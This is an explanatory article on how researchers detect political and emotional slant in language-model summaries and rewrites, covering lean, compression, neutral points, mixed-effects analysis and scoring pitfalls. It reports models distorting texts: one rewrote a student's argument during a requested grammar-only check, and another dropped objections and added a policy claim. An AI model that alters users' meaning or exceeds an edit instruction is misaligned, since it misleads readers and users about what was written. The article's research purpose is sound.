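# Political and emotional slant in summaries and rewrites by language models

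## What it means for a summary or rewrite to be slanted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can turn one text into another. Given a news article, a model returns a few sentences. Given the rough draft of a post, it returns a smoother one. The new text is slanted if its meaning departs from the old one's in a particular direction: toward the political left or right, toward the middle of a dispute, toward a sunnier tone, or toward gentler criticism. These departures need not occur together, and an invented example shows how they come apart. Suppose a local newspaper prints this column:

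> The rent cap was a mistake, and the council should repeal it this spring. Since the cap took effect, builders have withdrawn plans for 400 apartments and the waiting list for a lease has doubled. People who already had an apartment pay about $90 a month less, but everyone still looking for one is worse off. The mayor ignored the city's own economists and has been reckless with other people's lives.

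A reader asks a model for a summary. A faithful one might run:

> The columnist calls the rent cap a mistake and wants the council to repeal it this spring. Builders have withdrawn plans for 400 apartments and the waiting list has doubled. Existing tenants save about $90 a month, but people still looking are worse off. The columnist calls the mayor reckless for ignoring the city's economists.

A summary with a random mistake might match the faithful one word for word, except that builders have withdrawn plans for 40 apartments. A summary that has moved toward a political side, here the side that favors rent caps, might run:

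> The rent cap saves existing tenants about $90 a month. Developers have responded by pulling 400 planned apartments, and the waiting list has doubled. The columnist wants the council to fix the cap this spring so that it also works for people still looking, and calls the mayor reckless for ignoring the city's economists.

And a milder one:

> The columnist believes the rent cap was a mistake and wants the council to repeal it this spring. Builders have withdrawn plans for 400 apartments and the waiting list has doubled. Existing tenants save about $90 a month, while others face a harder search. The columnist feels the mayor could have paid closer attention to the city's economists.

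The column is the *source*, and each summary is an *output*. *Stance* means whether a text is for, against or neutral on a stated question. The column is against keeping the city's rent cap. *Sentiment* means how positive or negative the wording is, whatever the stance, and the column's wording is harsh. The summary about fixing the cap changes the stance, since someone who wants to fix a cap wants to keep it, but it keeps the harsh word about the mayor. The milder summary changes the sentiment but not the stance.

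Researchers measure such changes by scoring the source and the output on the same scale and subtracting the source's score from the output's. The result is the *signed shift*, and its sign shows the direction of the change. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale on which 0 means against and 1 means in favor. If the column scored 0.1 on that scale and the summary about fixing the cap scored 0.6, the signed shift would be +0.5. The milder summary would have a signed shift near zero for stance and a positive one for sentiment.

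Calling the +0.5 a move to the left also assumes that the left in this city supports rent caps and the right opposes them. That is reasonable for rent caps, but a similar assumption would be less safe for some other questions, such as nuclear energy.

### Leaving out, rewording and adding

A model can change a source's meaning by leaving material out, rewording what it keeps, or adding something new. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of all three from real essays. The essays were argumentative drafts about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers gave each draft, along with a human expert's feedback, to three commercial models and asked for revisions ranging from general improvement to a grammar check.

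One student's draft listed four objections to self-driving cars before concluding in their favor. The objections were that the cars would not eliminate accidents, people would need time to learn the technology, other industries would lose money, and the cars could not make the decisions that some situations require. In its general revision, GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, kept the student's stance but removed all four objections. It left only a concession that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation.

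In the grammar check, Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model, changed a student's argument despite an instruction to fix surface errors and leave the content alone. The student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. In the model's version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. This reverses the comparison, so the first half of the sentence now counts against the second. The new version also drops "perhaps" and turns a doubt about whether to adopt the cars into a question of when.

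Additions can matter just as much. The first student's paragraph ended by saying that the benefits come to the forefront. GPT-5-mini's revision ended by calling continued investment and deployment "the responsible course", a policy recommendation the student had not made.

The three often occur together. Tsirtsis and colleagues open with an imagined user who drafts a post suggesting that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalizing education. The user clicks a button to improve the post and gets back a call to "embrace" AI and "revolutionize education for every student". The rewording removes "might", and the rewrite adds the claim about a revolution. The draft was already favorable to AI, and the new version is much more so. A signed shift can therefore move a text away from the middle as well as toward it.

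Omissions need more careful judgment than rewording or additions, because a summary has to leave things out. The faithful summary of the rent column drops the phrase about other people's lives, but that doesn't make it slanted. An omission matters here if the missing material bears on the writer's position or how strongly the writer holds it. Omissions are harder to justify in a rewrite of the same length as its source, because it has room for everything.

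### How true sentences add up to a slanted summary

Omission also explains why checking the facts of a summary does not settle whether it is slanted. Here is another invented summary of the rent column:

> Existing tenants pay about $90 a month less since the rent cap took effect. The columnist wants the council to act on the cap this spring.

Both sentences are true to the source, but a reader who saw nothing else would probably think the columnist supports the cap and perhaps wants to extend it. A summary that left out only the $90 would slant the other way, making the columnist seem to see no benefit in the cap.

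The usual test of a summary's accuracy cannot detect slant that comes from omission. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, audited three web browsers' summaries of news articles. They split each summary into sentences and used a language model to judge whether the article supports each sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. The accuracy score is the share of sentences that the article supports. The two-sentence summary above would get full marks, because this method can detect bad rewording and unsupported additions but not omissions. The researchers also read 90 summaries closely and found that the inaccuracies were mostly loose rephrasing and extra background, and seldom outright invention. That finding does not cover what the summaries omitted. The researchers scored political and emotional content separately, by comparing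 the whole article with the whole summary.

A summary can also be inaccurate with almost no slant. The summary with 40 apartments instead of 400 gets the number wrong, but it keeps the columnist's view that the cap is a mistake and should be removed.

### A lean, compression and random error

The figure of 40 apartments slightly favors the rent cap, since it makes the damage look smaller. But if the reader asked for the summary again, the model might write 4,000, or get the number right. Finding out whether a change is part of a pattern requires many texts, not just one output, and the choice of texts matters.

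If a model summarizes 100 columns about the rent cap, half for it and half against, some summaries will come out a little more favorable to the cap than their sources and others a little less. These shifts are *random error* if they vary from text to text, or from one run to the next, and cancel out on average. Random error can do real harm to a columnist whose numbers come out wrong, but it doesn't favor either side.

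If the summaries are on average more favorable to the cap than the columns were, the model has a *lean*. Its summaries make supporters sound surer than they were, opponents less sure, or both.

*Compression* pulls both camps' columns toward a middle point. A demand for repeal becomes a request that the council reconsider, and a description of the cap as a lifeline becomes a mention of some advantages. Because the opponents' columns shift toward the cap and the supporters' columns shift away from it, the average shift may be close to zero, as it would be with random error. But with compression, anyone who knows where a column started can predict which way its summary will move. Seeing this pattern requires looking at the two camps separately.

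Compression, in which summaries move toward the middle of the scale, is easy to confuse with a lean. A model tested only on columns against a cap would make every summary more favorable to the cap and so seem to support it, while the same model tested only on supporters' columns would seem to oppose it. A shift therefore counts as a lean only if the sources represent both sides of the scale equally.

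A model can also moderate texts and favor one side at the same time. Tsirtsis and colleagues use the term *neutral point* for the score that a model leaves unchanged while pulling other texts toward it. This point need not be in the middle of the scale. Suppose it lies somewhat on the side of the rent cap. Columns against the cap then shift a lot toward support, while the most enthusiastic columns in its favor shift back only a little. Lukewarm support becomes stronger. The summaries are less extreme than the columns but, on average, more favorable to the cap. A critic who says the model takes sides and a defender who says it moderates everyone could both be right.

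People will disagree about whether compression is a fault. A reader who wants the news without heated language may welcome it. But if a columnist called for repeal and the compressed version leaves readers thinking the columnist called for a review, it has lost the point of the column.

### Political direction and tone

A summary can be calmer without being more centrist. People can support or oppose a rent cap in a cheerful or angry tone, and a summary can likewise become more positive while its position stays the same, as in the milder one above. Political direction and sentiment therefore need separate scales.

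In their audit, Xia and colleagues rated the ideology of each article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right, and separately rated its attitude to Democrats and its attitude to Republicans. They also rated negativity, anger and fear on separate scales. The browsers' summaries toned down anger far more often than fear.

The two kinds of scale are hardest to keep apart when a text criticizes a political party, because criticism is both negative wording and evidence of the writer's position. Suppose a model softens every harsh sentence to the same degree, whoever the target is. If most of the articles it summarizes attack Republicans, its summaries will on average be less critical of Republicans than the articles were, and the same is true for Democrats. A study that measured only attitudes to the parties could report a political lean in either case, even though the model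 had only softened the wording. Such imbalances are common enough. In the US news that Xia and colleagues collected, articles hostile to Republicans outnumbered articles hostile to Democrats by about two to one.

A single sentiment score can also fail to show that a text has become more emotional. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models' edits roughly doubled both the positive and the negative language in the student essays. Much of that change could disappear in a score that subtracts negative language from positive.

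### Where people meet these outputs

Most people who read a model's summary have probably done so on a search page. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, have more than 2.5 billion users a month, according to *I/O 2026*, a speech by the company's chief executive (Pichai, 2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, in which six in ten said they read such summaries and another one in ten were not sure. In the nine countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), 57% of respondents had seen or used AI answers or summaries in search during the previous week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point news summary made by AI, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway*, by the report's co-author Simon (2026).

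Browsers can now summarize the page a user has open. Google's Chrome does this with Gemini, Microsoft's Edge with Copilot, and Perplexity's Comet with its own assistant. Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, reported in August that the Chrome feature had reached Android phones across the United States. People often read such a summary instead of the article, so they have nothing to compare it with. In the Reuters Institute survey, 64% gave a faster and easier answer as a main reason for using AI, while 21% said they got more reliable information from it.

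Shoppers see summaries of other customers' reviews. Amazon counts hundreds of millions of weekly impressions for its review highlights, though an impression means only that the summary appeared on a screen.

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists writing among the leading uses. According to United Nations University's account of 2025 usage data, two-thirds of writing requests involve editing, critiquing or translating the user's own text. These users can compare the output with their draft, but their readers usually can't. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a button for improving posts, which it dropped in 2026.

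On X (formerly Twitter), the "Explain this post" feature uses the model Grok to add context to a user's post. The original post stays in place, and any slant comes from what Grok adds.

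## Telling a lean from random error

To find out whether a model has a lean, researchers study its signed shifts over many texts. In symbols, the shift for one text is

*d* = *y* − *x*

where *x* is the source's score and *y* is the output's. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), a negative shift is a move to the left.

A lean shows up in the average signed shift, with left as negative and right as positive, rather than in the size of the shifts. Suppose model A moves half of its texts 0.3 to the left and the other half 0.3 to the right, at random, while model B moves every text 0.1 to the left. Model A's shifts are three times as large, but they average zero. Model B's average −0.1, so if the source texts came equally from both sides, only model B has a lean.

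Medical researchers compare instruments in the same way. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, compared blood pressure readings from the finger and the arm. The finger readings were 4.3 mm Hg higher on average, an estimate of the bias. The standard deviation of the differences, a measure of their spread, was 14.6 mm Hg, so for any one person the finger reading might be 24 below the arm reading or 33 above it. A lean in summaries can be just as hard to see in one text. If a model's average shift is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.4, about 45% of its outputs will still be further right than their sources.

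### The neutral point

Telling compression from random error requires knowing how the shift depends on where the source started. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this with a straight line:

*y* = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*

Here *v* is the neutral point, and the output's score is a weighted average of the source's score and *v*. The weight *m* is the share of the source's distance from the neutral point that survives. If *m* is 1, the model leaves every score alone. If *m* is 0, every output lands on *v*. Subtracting *x* from both sides gives the signed shift:

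*d* = (1 − *m*)(*v* − *x*)

The farther a text is from the neutral point, the more it moves. Averaging over all the texts gives

average *d* = (1 − *m*)(*v* − average *x*)

If the sources average 0, the middle of the scale, then the lean is the average shift, (1 − *m*)*v*. A model that compresses without leaning has a neutral point of 0, and one that compresses toward the left has a negative neutral point.

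Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) fitted the same kind of line in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, drawing on research into how stories change as people retell them. They had a model rewrite a text, gave the result to another copy of the model, and continued for 50 rounds. The line predicted the last version's score from the original's, for positivity, toxicity, reading difficulty and length. It gave the point toward which the texts converged and the strength of the pull. These strengths are not comparable with those from a single rewrite. If each rewrite kept 90% of a text's distance from the neutral point, 50 rewrites would keep about half a percent, although the neutral point would be the same.

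A straight line does not fit every model. If a model moves every text 0.1 to the left, *m* is 1 and there is no neutral point. If it moves both camps left, but one farther than the other, the formula puts *v* beyond the end of the scale. Tsirtsis and colleagues rule out both cases in their theory by assuming that *m* lies between 0 and 1 and that no output leaves the scale. For simulations based on real rewrites, they fitted a flexible curve instead.

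### Why the mix of sources matters

Suppose a model summarizes left-wing columns that average −0.6 and right-wing columns that average +0.6. The left-wing summaries average −0.5 and the right-wing ones +0.3. The left-wing texts have shifted by +0.1 and the right-wing texts by −0.3, so both have moved toward zero, but the right-wing texts have moved three times as far.

The sources were 1.2 apart and the outputs are 0.8 apart, so *m* is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67. The neutral point is −0.3. As a check, a source at −0.6 is 0.3 to the left of that point and should move a third of the way toward it, or +0.1. A source at +0.6 is 0.9 to the right and should move by −0.3. Both predictions match the observed shifts.

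With equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing columns, the average shift is −0.1, a lean to the left. But the same model, treating each column exactly as before, gives other averages when the mix changes:

| Share of left-wing sources | Average source score | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.60 | +0.10 |
| 80% | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| 75% | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 20% | +0.36 | −0.22 |

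With 80% left-wing sources, the average shift is +0.02. A researcher who saw only that number would conclude that the model is neutral or leans very slightly right. At 75%, the average source is exactly at the neutral point and the average shift is zero. Someone who collected news articles without checking their politics could get any of these results.

Researchers can avoid the problem by balancing the sample or by including each source's stance in the analysis. Tsirtsis and colleagues did both. For each topic, they sampled up to 200 posts in favor and up to 200 against.

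The average score of the sources has to be near the middle, even when there are equal numbers from each camp, because one camp's texts may be more extreme than the other's. A model with *m* = 0.67 and a neutral point of exactly 0 compresses but has no lean. If its left-wing sources average −0.8 and an equal number of right-wing sources average +0.4, the average shift is about +0.07, and the model appears to lean right.

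### Five rewrites are not five texts

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce a different output each time. The wording of the request also matters. Asking a model to make a post more engaging might well produce stronger opinions than asking it to polish the post. Studies therefore use several prompts and collect several outputs from each. Tsirtsis and colleagues used three prompts and five outputs per prompt, for a total of 15 rewrites of every post.

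Those 15 rewrites are not independent evidence, because they all start from the same post. If the post contains a sarcastic remark that the model takes literally, most of the rewrites may go wrong in the same direction. The sample size is therefore the number of posts, so 6,000 rewrites of 400 posts are still a sample of 400.

Extra rewrites of the same text add less information when their shifts are more similar. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. On one of its measures, answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.266. The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + 19 × 0.266, or about 6, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 396 independent ones. By the same rule, if the shifts in five rewrites of a text had a correlation of 0.6, the five would carry about as much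 information as 1.5 independent ones.

Treating related answers as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reanalyzed a reading test for language models that asks many questions about each passage. The correct standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, was three times as large as the one calculated by treating all the questions as independent. Sometimes the conclusion still holds after the correction. For example, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) first treated 837 chatbot answers as independent, and a second analysis that allowed for shared prompts and countries confirmed the main result.

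Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, makes its outputs more alike, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise because it changes the behavior under study. Suppose a model at its normal setting moves a text 0.1 to the left in 60% of runs and 0.1 to the right in the other 40%, for an average shift of 0.02 to the left. With the randomness removed, the model might move the text 0.1 to the left every time, which is five times the average shift users get at the normal setting.

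### The mixed-effects formula

A mixed-effects model is a regression that allows for repeated measurements of the same text or prompt. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who work at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute, fitted this one separately for each topic and language model:

`β ~ 1 + original stance + (1 | human-written text) + (1 | user prompt variant)`

The symbol β stands for the signed shift, and the "~" means that the terms on the right are there to explain it.

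The plain **1** is the intercept, which Tsirtsis and colleagues read as the average bias over all pairs of posts and rewrites. That reading depends on how the two stances are coded. If left is −½ and right is +½, the intercept is the midpoint between the average shifts of the left-wing and right-wing texts. In the worked example, this would be −0.1, which is the lean. If left is 0 and right is 1, the intercept is the average shift of the left-wing texts alone. This would be +0.1, the opposite sign from the lean.

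**Original stance** records whether the human-written post was for or against. Its coefficient is the difference between the two camps' shifts, −0.4 in the worked example. A negative value means that the camps moved closer together, so this term measures compression. It also corrects for an unbalanced sample. If 80% of the columns are left-wing, the regression still estimates a shift of +0.1 for the left and −0.3 for the right, and the intercept is still −0.1. This works only if the sample has enough right-wing columns to estimate their shift well. The term also treats all texts in a camp alike, so it can't correct for one camp being more extreme.

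The term **(1 | human-written text)** gives each post its own adjustment, up or down, shared by all its rewrites. The sarcastic post from before would get a large one. This keeps the analysis from counting 15 similar rewrites as 15 separate confirmations.

**(1 | user prompt variant)** does the same for each of the three prompts, in case one of them pushes every post in some direction. But three prompts give only a rough idea of how much other wordings would matter.

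The terms with a bar are *random effects* and the others are *fixed effects*. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) explains the difference. A fixed effect covers possibilities that a study can observe completely, such as for and against. A random effect treats the observed cases as a sample from a larger population. Posts are a random effect here because the aim is to learn about posts in general.

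The remainder is the variation that the formula's terms do not explain. It includes variation between runs, as well as the effects of combinations for which the formula has no term. For example, a request for a more engaging post might push angry posts further than calm ones. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) warns against describing the remainder of a similar model as pure noise between repeats.

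If the sources are news articles and several come from each newspaper, the analyst should also add a term for the newspaper while keeping the one for the article. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about grouped questions. When several models answer the same questions, the comparison gets its precision from the term for the individual question, which a term for the group can't replace.

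Tsirtsis and colleagues used a Bayesian version of the regression, which gives a 95% credible interval for the intercept. They counted a bias as statistically significant if the interval excluded zero. Their main analysis left out rewrites that switched sides, reasoning that few users would post one. Those are often the largest shifts, so leaving them out probably understates a lean. They included these rewrites in a second analysis and reached similar conclusions.

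### How many texts a study needs

A small lean is easy to miss among large random shifts. The number of texts needed to detect it depends on the size of the lean, the spread of the shifts, and how much risk of error the researcher accepts. Common choices are a 5% chance of reporting a lean when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting one that exists, known as 80% power. To detect a lean of 0.05 when the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4, the calculation is

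*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4² / 0.05² ≈ 500 texts

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the lean, halving the lean quadruples the number of texts needed. Detecting the lean of 0.1 in the worked example would take about 125 texts, and detecting a lean of 0.025 would take about 2,000.

More rewrites per text help up to a point. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models that separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers, and only the second kind shrinks with repetition. The same applies to texts and their rewrites. Suppose that, of the total variance of 0.16 (0.4 squared), 0.10 comes from differences between texts and 0.06 from differences between runs. With five rewrites of each text, the 0.06 falls to 0.012 and the study needs about 350 texts instead of 500. With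 unlimited rewrites it would still need more than 300. A study with only 100 texts could not reliably detect a lean much below 0.09, however many times each text was rewritten.

Including the original stance in the regression also reduces the number of texts needed. In the worked example, the two camps' shifts lie 0.2 on either side of the average, which adds 0.04 to the variance. If the variance of 0.16 includes that amount and the regression accounts for it, about 375 texts are enough.

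### When random error looks like compression

Random error cancels out over a whole population of texts, but not necessarily over the texts a researcher selects. Many studies choose sources with extreme scores because clearly left-wing or right-wing texts seem to make the best test. Some texts that score −0.6 really belong there, but others are milder texts that the scoring tool placed too far left. Fewer are texts that it placed too far right, because texts become scarcer toward the extremes. When the tool scores the outputs, it makes new errors, which are no more likely to point left than right. The outputs therefore score closer to the middle on average, even if the model has changed nothing of substance.

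This is *regression to the mean*. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) shows how it has misled psychologists who select participants by their score on one test and then study their results on another. In a simulation of 200 people, the two scores correlated at 0.28. The bottom quarter on one test averaged 1.31 standard deviations below the mean on that test, but only 0.34 below on the other. When both scores have the same spread, the expected distance from the mean on the second test is the distance on the first multiplied by the correlation.

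Suppose a model rewrites a large pool of columns whose true positions have a standard deviation of 0.4 around the middle of the scale, and the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between two independent scorings of the same column is then 0.8. Even if the model rewords each column without changing its position, sources scored at −0.6 will have outputs that score −0.48 on average, and sources scored at +0.6 will have outputs that average +0.48. An analyst would find *m* = 0.8 and wrongly report compression.

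The same artifact can produce a false lean, even in a balanced sample. Scores regress toward the average of the pool the texts came from, which may not be the middle of the scale. If the pool averages −0.2 and the researcher picks equal numbers of columns at −0.6 and +0.6, the outputs will average −0.52 and +0.44. The average shift is −0.04, nearly as large as the lean that 500 texts are meant to detect, even though the model added no slant. Collecting more texts would make the false result look more certain.

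Bland and Altman describe a related problem with graphs that plot the difference between two measurements against the first one. These graphs usually slope downward, as if high readings fell and low readings rose, because an error in the first measurement appears on both axes with opposite signs. Plotting the difference against the second measurement tends to give an upward slope. In their blood pressure data, the correlation was −0.14 in the first plot and +0.44 in the second. They recommend plotting the difference against the average of the two measurements, which gives no slope if both sets of measurements are equally spread out.

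Comparing the spread of source and output scores is therefore a simple check for compression, provided the sources are a whole pool and not just its extremes. Real compression narrows the spread, while regression to the mean leaves it unchanged. In the example with scoring errors, the source scores have a standard deviation of 0.45. The output scores would have the same standard deviation if the model changed nothing, but 0.38 if it kept only 80% of each column's distance from the middle. The check can miss compression if the model also adds a lot of random error, because that widens the spread again.

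The ends of the scale cause a similar problem. Suppose a column and its summary both belong at −0.9, and the tool is equally likely to score the summary 0.2 too far left or right. The score can't go below −1, so the two results are −1 and −0.7, which average −0.85, and the summary seems to have moved toward the center. Summaries of columns near +1 also seem to move toward the center, while those of columns in the middle don't move on average, just as with compression. The problem is worse on a coarse scale, such as the five-point ideology scale that Xia and colleagues used, where any misjudgment of a far-left article's summary places it too close to the center.

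Psychologists have argued for decades over how to tell a lean from random error. People tend to overestimate how well they did on hard tests and underestimate how well they did on easy ones, and some researchers attributed this to a bias in human thinking. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, objected that these researchers had paid too little attention to the ends of the scale and to regression effects.

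### Checking against something that should not move

One remedy for regression to the mean is to score each source twice. Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) recommends selecting cases by one baseline measurement and using another in the analysis. In the example of the model that changes nothing, columns that scored −0.6 at selection would average −0.48 at the second scoring, the same as their outputs, so the false compression disappears.

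But the second score must be independent of the first. Many scoring programs give the same number, and so the same error, every time they score the same text. In that case, the second score should come from a different tool or a person, though even different tools can share errors.

Human revisions are another baseline. If people revise the same sources and the researcher scores their versions with the same tool, regression to the mean and the limits of the scale should affect both sets of outputs about equally. Suppose the human versions of left-wing columns move 0.12 toward the center and the model's versions move 0.20. The extra 0.08 is better evidence of compression by the model than the full 0.20. The essays on self-driving cars allow this comparison because students revised their own drafts. However, people may also soften what they revise, so the comparison measures the model only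 relative to human habits.

Even with these precautions, a study that runs many tests can find false leans by chance. The post-improvement experiment of Tsirtsis and colleagues, for example, had nine language models and six topics, which make 54 combinations. If no model leaned on anything, 54 tests at the 5% level would still produce two or three false leans on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 94%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Detecting a lean of 0.05 in each combination would then take about 1,100 texts instead of 500. Statisticians often use Tukey's adjustment, which is less strict, to compare every model with every other, but *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* notes that it is only approximate in a mixed-effects model.

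### Swapping the names

Researchers can also change only the politics of a source. If an article criticizes a Republican senator, they replace the name and party with a Democrat's, have the model summarize both versions, and compare the summaries. Both versions are equally long and harsh, so a model that softens criticism regardless of party should soften both equally. The comparison also needs fewer texts, because whatever makes an article hard to summarize affects both versions and largely cancels out. For summaries of a debate, researchers can change the order of the speakers without changing their speeches.

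Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, replaced Donald Trump's name with Joe Biden's, or the reverse, in news articles from 2020 and 2021. The articles included 157,648 that mentioned Trump but not Biden and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. As a check, they also made versions with Barack Obama and George W. Bush. Four systems summarized the original and altered articles. PreSumm copies sentences from the article, while Pegasus, BART and ProphetNet write their own. All four are older and much smaller than today's chatbots.

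When the president's name in an article was changed, the three systems that write their own sentences named Trump less often than the other president. They were also less likely to use the word "administration" in summaries of articles about Trump, which Zhou and Tan interpret as presenting his presidency as more individual. The summaries differed most when the article focused on the person whose name had changed.

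Most of the systems also tended to associate Biden with the title "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, when he was president. The three that write their own sentences were trained to summarize using news from 2007 to 2015, and Biden was vice president for most of that time. This difference between the two men may reflect outdated training data more than politics.

Swapping names makes some articles describe events that never happened to the new person, and a model may react to that mismatch. Making the swap in both directions helps, because a reaction to mismatches alone should affect Trump's name in a Biden article and Biden's name in a Trump article in the same way. With more than 150,000 pairs, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so significance alone does not mean that a reader would notice it. Swapping also helps little with a text like the rent column, which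 has no name to exchange and where the slant would lie in how an argument is treated.

Zhou and Tan declined to call the summaries "anti-Trump" or anti-conservative. A summary that mentions Trump less often could play down his achievements or spare him blame, depending on the article. Deciding which it does requires a view of what an ideal summary of each version would look like, and they left that question open.

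## Who does the scoring, and what counts as neutral

Researchers can get the scores behind a signed shift by looking up a text's words in a list, training a classifier, using the political rating of the outlet that published the text, or asking a language model or people to rate it. Each method produces its own errors, and some of these look exactly like a lean or compression.

### Word lists

VADER, a free program for measuring sentiment, has a list of about 7,500 words and symbols that people rated from very negative to very positive. It adds up the ratings of the words in a text, with adjustments for negation, exclamation marks and words such as "very". It then converts the total, *S*, to a score between −1 and +1:

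score = *S* / √(*S*² + 15)

Scoring with a word list takes little computing power, always gives the same text the same score, and lets anyone check which words produced it. But it ignores what the words are about. A report on a murder trial gets a negative score even if its tone is flat. The complaint in the rent column that the waiting list has doubled contains no emotional words, so the program doesn't detect it.

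The formula also causes a problem with summaries, because longer texts have larger totals. If the ratings in an article add up to −20, its score is −0.98. A summary a tenth as long, with the same proportion of negative words, has a total of −2 and a score of −0.46. The signed shift is +0.52, although the tone is the same. Scores for summaries of positive articles fall in the same way, so the result looks like compression toward neutral. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the scores largely avoids this.

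Political word lists work similarly. The researcher David Rozado compiled two lists of 1,000 two-word phrases, one of phrases that Democrats in the US Congress use disproportionately and one of phrases that Republicans do. "Gun violence" and "minimum wage" are typical of Democrats. Lists like these can show that a summary has replaced one party's term with the other's. However, a column against raising the minimum wage may use that phrase ten times and score as Democratic. A faithful summary that uses it once will then seem to have moved the text to the right.

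### Classifiers and outlet labels

An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content get similar numbers. To build a classifier, researchers collect texts with known labels, such as left and right, and have a program find the boundary that best separates the two groups of embeddings. A new text's score depends on which side of the boundary its embedding falls and how far from the boundary it is.

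Such a classifier can pick up patterns that no one would think to put in a word list, but some of them have nothing to do with politics. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, mention two known difficulties. The first is domain shift, which means that a classifier trained on one kind of text, such as full articles, may do badly on another, such as summaries. The second is source confounding, which means that it may learn to recognize the newspaper instead of the politics. If most of its left-wing examples came from three newspapers, it may respond to their house style. A summary removes the house style, so the summary could score closer to the middle than the article even if the argument is intact.

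Researchers often label articles by their outlet, which lets them label thousands at once. But a left-wing newspaper also prints wire reports, weather stories and the occasional conservative guest column. A language model's summary has no outlet, so researchers have to score its text instead. Suppose they label every article from left-wing papers −0.6, although the text of those articles averages about −0.2. Faithful summaries will also average about −0.2, so they will seem to have moved 0.4 toward the center. AllSides, a company that rates the politics of US news, also has experts label individual articles, which avoids this problem.

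### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that scores texts for a study. It needs no training examples and can follow sarcasm or a reference to last week's news. Kennedy and colleagues tested nine models on 12,000 news articles with AllSides labels, split equally among left, center and right. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the label 48% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The commercial models chose "center" too often. Some of the disagreement may arise because three categories are coarse and the models did not have AllSides' instructions.

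Kennedy and colleagues also had the models summarize a separate set of 1,000 articles, and used Gemini 3 Pro to label the summaries. When the models were told to be faithful, their summaries got the same label as the articles only about 38% to 44% of the time. Most of this mismatch could come from Gemini's labeling rather than from a loss of political character, since its agreement with AllSides on the original articles in the first test works out to only about 47%.

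Judges can also confuse tone with ideology. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared AllSides experts with model judges on a scale where left is 0, center is 1 and right is 2. The experts placed articles with relatively warm wording about Donald Trump 0.135 further right than articles with relatively cold wording about him. The difference was 0.255 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.316 for Llama 3.3 and 0.158 for a version of GPT-4o-mini trained on AllSides labels. The experts' figure narrowly missed statistical significance, and because Chatterjee compared existing articles instead of rewriting them, other differences between the articles may have contributed. If the pattern holds for summaries, a model that hasn't been trained on expert labels will rate softening an insult to Trump as a larger shift to the right than an expert would.

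An article's topic affects some judges' scores. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), a study of a tool that tracks news coverage, found that its model judge associated climate change with Democrats and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued. An article and its summary usually share a main topic, so much of this error cancels out when researchers subtract one score from the other. It doesn't cancel out if, for example, the summary of an article on housing drops a passage about crime.

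The instructions to the judge matter too. The prompts in *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, define "center" as either showing little bias or balancing left and right perspectives. A bland summary and one that quotes angry partisans on both sides could therefore get the same label. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of two encyclopedias, gave its judges a definition of neutrality inspired by Wikipedia's policy. Repeating the ratings without that definition for 100 pairs of articles changed about 14% of them, but only about 4% flipped between positive and negative.

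### How a judge creates a false lean

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models frequently classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. Suppose a judge with this habit scores strongly partisan columns correctly but places milder ones 0.1 too far left. A model that halves every column's distance from the center, without favoring either side, then gets these scores:

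| | True source | True output | Judge's source score | Judge's output score | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing columns | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Right-wing columns | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

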